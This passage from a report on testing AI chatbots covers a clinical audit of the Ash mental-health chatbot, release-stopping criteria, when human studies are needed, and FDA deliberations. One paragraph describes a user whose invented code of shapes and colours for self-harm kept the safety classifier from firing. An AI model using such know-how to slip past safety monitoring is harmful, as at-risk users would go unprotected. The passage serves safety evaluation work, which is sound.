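Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, show how such monitoring can work. They audited 20,000 conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide risk or self-harm. Ash's separate safety classifier had already caught many of the conversations the model flagged. Clinicians read the rest and confirmed real risk in 80 of them. The chatbot itself had offered crisis resources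 in 77 of those 80.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three failures in 800 flagged conversations. However, clinicians found no risk in 264 of the 800. The chatbot failed to offer crisis resources in 3 of the 80 cases where the classifier missed someone at risk, or 3.75%. All three involved self-harm without suicidal intent, and two of the users received crisis resources in other conversations within days.

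The audit also included a random sample of 600 conversations, which clinicians reviewed without knowing what the automatic checks had found. This sample is essential because reviewing only flagged conversations can't reveal what the flagging misses. Six of the 600 contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the chatbot offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers conclude that missed cases make up at most 0.5% of all conversations. But because the sample had only six such conversations, the chatbot's failure rate for people at risk could still be as high as 39%.

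Real users also do things that nobody would think to simulate. One Ash user invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later used only the code, the safety classifier didn't trigger.

### Results that should stop a release

A developer should decide what would stop a release before seeing any results, because it is tempting to explain away a bad one afterwards.

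Some failures should stop the release even if they happen only once, such as revealing another customer's data or discouraging someone from calling an ambulance. This applies in simulation too, unless the failure depends on something that couldn't happen in real use.

For success rates, the decision to release should depend on the confidence interval as well as the average. Suppose the new version succeeds with 66% of 353 people and the current one with 60% of another 353. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a loss of 1 percentage point to a gain of 13. A company that can tolerate a loss of up to 3 points could release the new version, but couldn't yet claim it is better.

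A rise in the average can hide harm to a smaller group. If success rises by 6 points for 80% of users and falls by 15 points for the other 20%, the average still rises by 1.8 points. A clear fall in one group should stop the release, at least for that group. But with five groups, there is a 23% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant change even if nothing has changed. An unexpected fall is therefore a reason to pause and test more people from that group before deciding.

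If tests with people clearly reverse the simulated ranking, the developer should follow the human result and stop using the simulator to discard versions until the cause is known. During the limited release, someone needs the authority to withdraw the new version immediately, and the old version has to be ready to replace it.

### When a human study can be smaller or unnecessary

A developer can skip the human study if the update hardly changes the conversation, mistakes are minor and reversible, and the simulator's results have recently matched those from people using the same product. All three conditions must hold, so the study is still needed if a mistake could injure someone, even with a well-checked simulator, or if the simulator is unchecked, even when the stakes are low.

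| Change | Human testing before full release |
|---|---|
| A faster database, with the same replies | None beyond normal monitoring |
| New wording in a film recommender | A small live test |
| A new language model in a customer-service agent | A final study, with fewer people if only a large drop would matter |
| An existing assistant in a new language | A study with speakers of that language |
| Different questions in a medical chatbot | A full study that includes what people decide to do |

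A "recent" check should cover the same simulator, similar tasks and similar users, and the assistant should not have undergone a major change since. Small changes can also add up. If ten updates each lower the success rate by 1 point, each may look harmless compared with the previous version, but together they lower it by 10 points. Developers should also compare each update with the last version that people tested, and repeat the human study once the differences have accumulated.

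A company could write such rules down in advance. According to Mondaq's *The AI Chatbot Is In*, FDA speakers have proposed something similar for generative AI devices in mental health. Manufacturers would submit a plan for monitoring performance and a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them.

### What regulators and developers expect

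The FDA hasn't yet decided how much human evidence it will require for medical devices that use generative AI. In August, it issued a discussion paper seeking views on evaluation before approval and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The paper contains 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). Comments were due by 19 October (Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

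HLTH (2026) reports that one option is for device manufacturers to combine standard benchmarks with clinical validation. Depending on the device's use and risk, the validation could involve past patient data, simulated patient interactions, review by independent clinicians, or tests in real clinics where the AI's output doesn't affect care. Simulated interactions could therefore be part of the evidence for some devices.

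The FDA's outside advisers have put more weight on trials with patients. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) covers their meeting about a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression. For versions sold without a prescription, the committee wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period. For children and adolescents, it called large, well-controlled trials critical. It also said participants should reflect real patients. The FDA had asked whether benchmarking or model-based evaluation could be an alternative way to show benefits and risks, but the summary records no endorsement of either.

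These discussions concern products intended to diagnose or treat illness, so they don't cover a shop's customer-service agent. Developers' advice varies. Anthropic's guide for agent developers gives human raters only a limited role. Bentley and colleagues say that VERA-MH shouldn't replace human oversight or serve as a general safety certificate. Stamatis and colleagues regard audits of real conversations as a supplement to pre-release testing. Some of the teams that Lu and colleagues interviewed try new features on coworkers first, but find the feedback biased and too limited to guide improvements.

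Crowell's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. That would get useful devices to patients sooner, but more of the devices' faults would first appear when people were already relying on them. The advisory committee wanted monitoring after approval to collect the same kind of evidence as was gathered before it. For a depression chatbot, that would mean continuing to track patients' symptoms.
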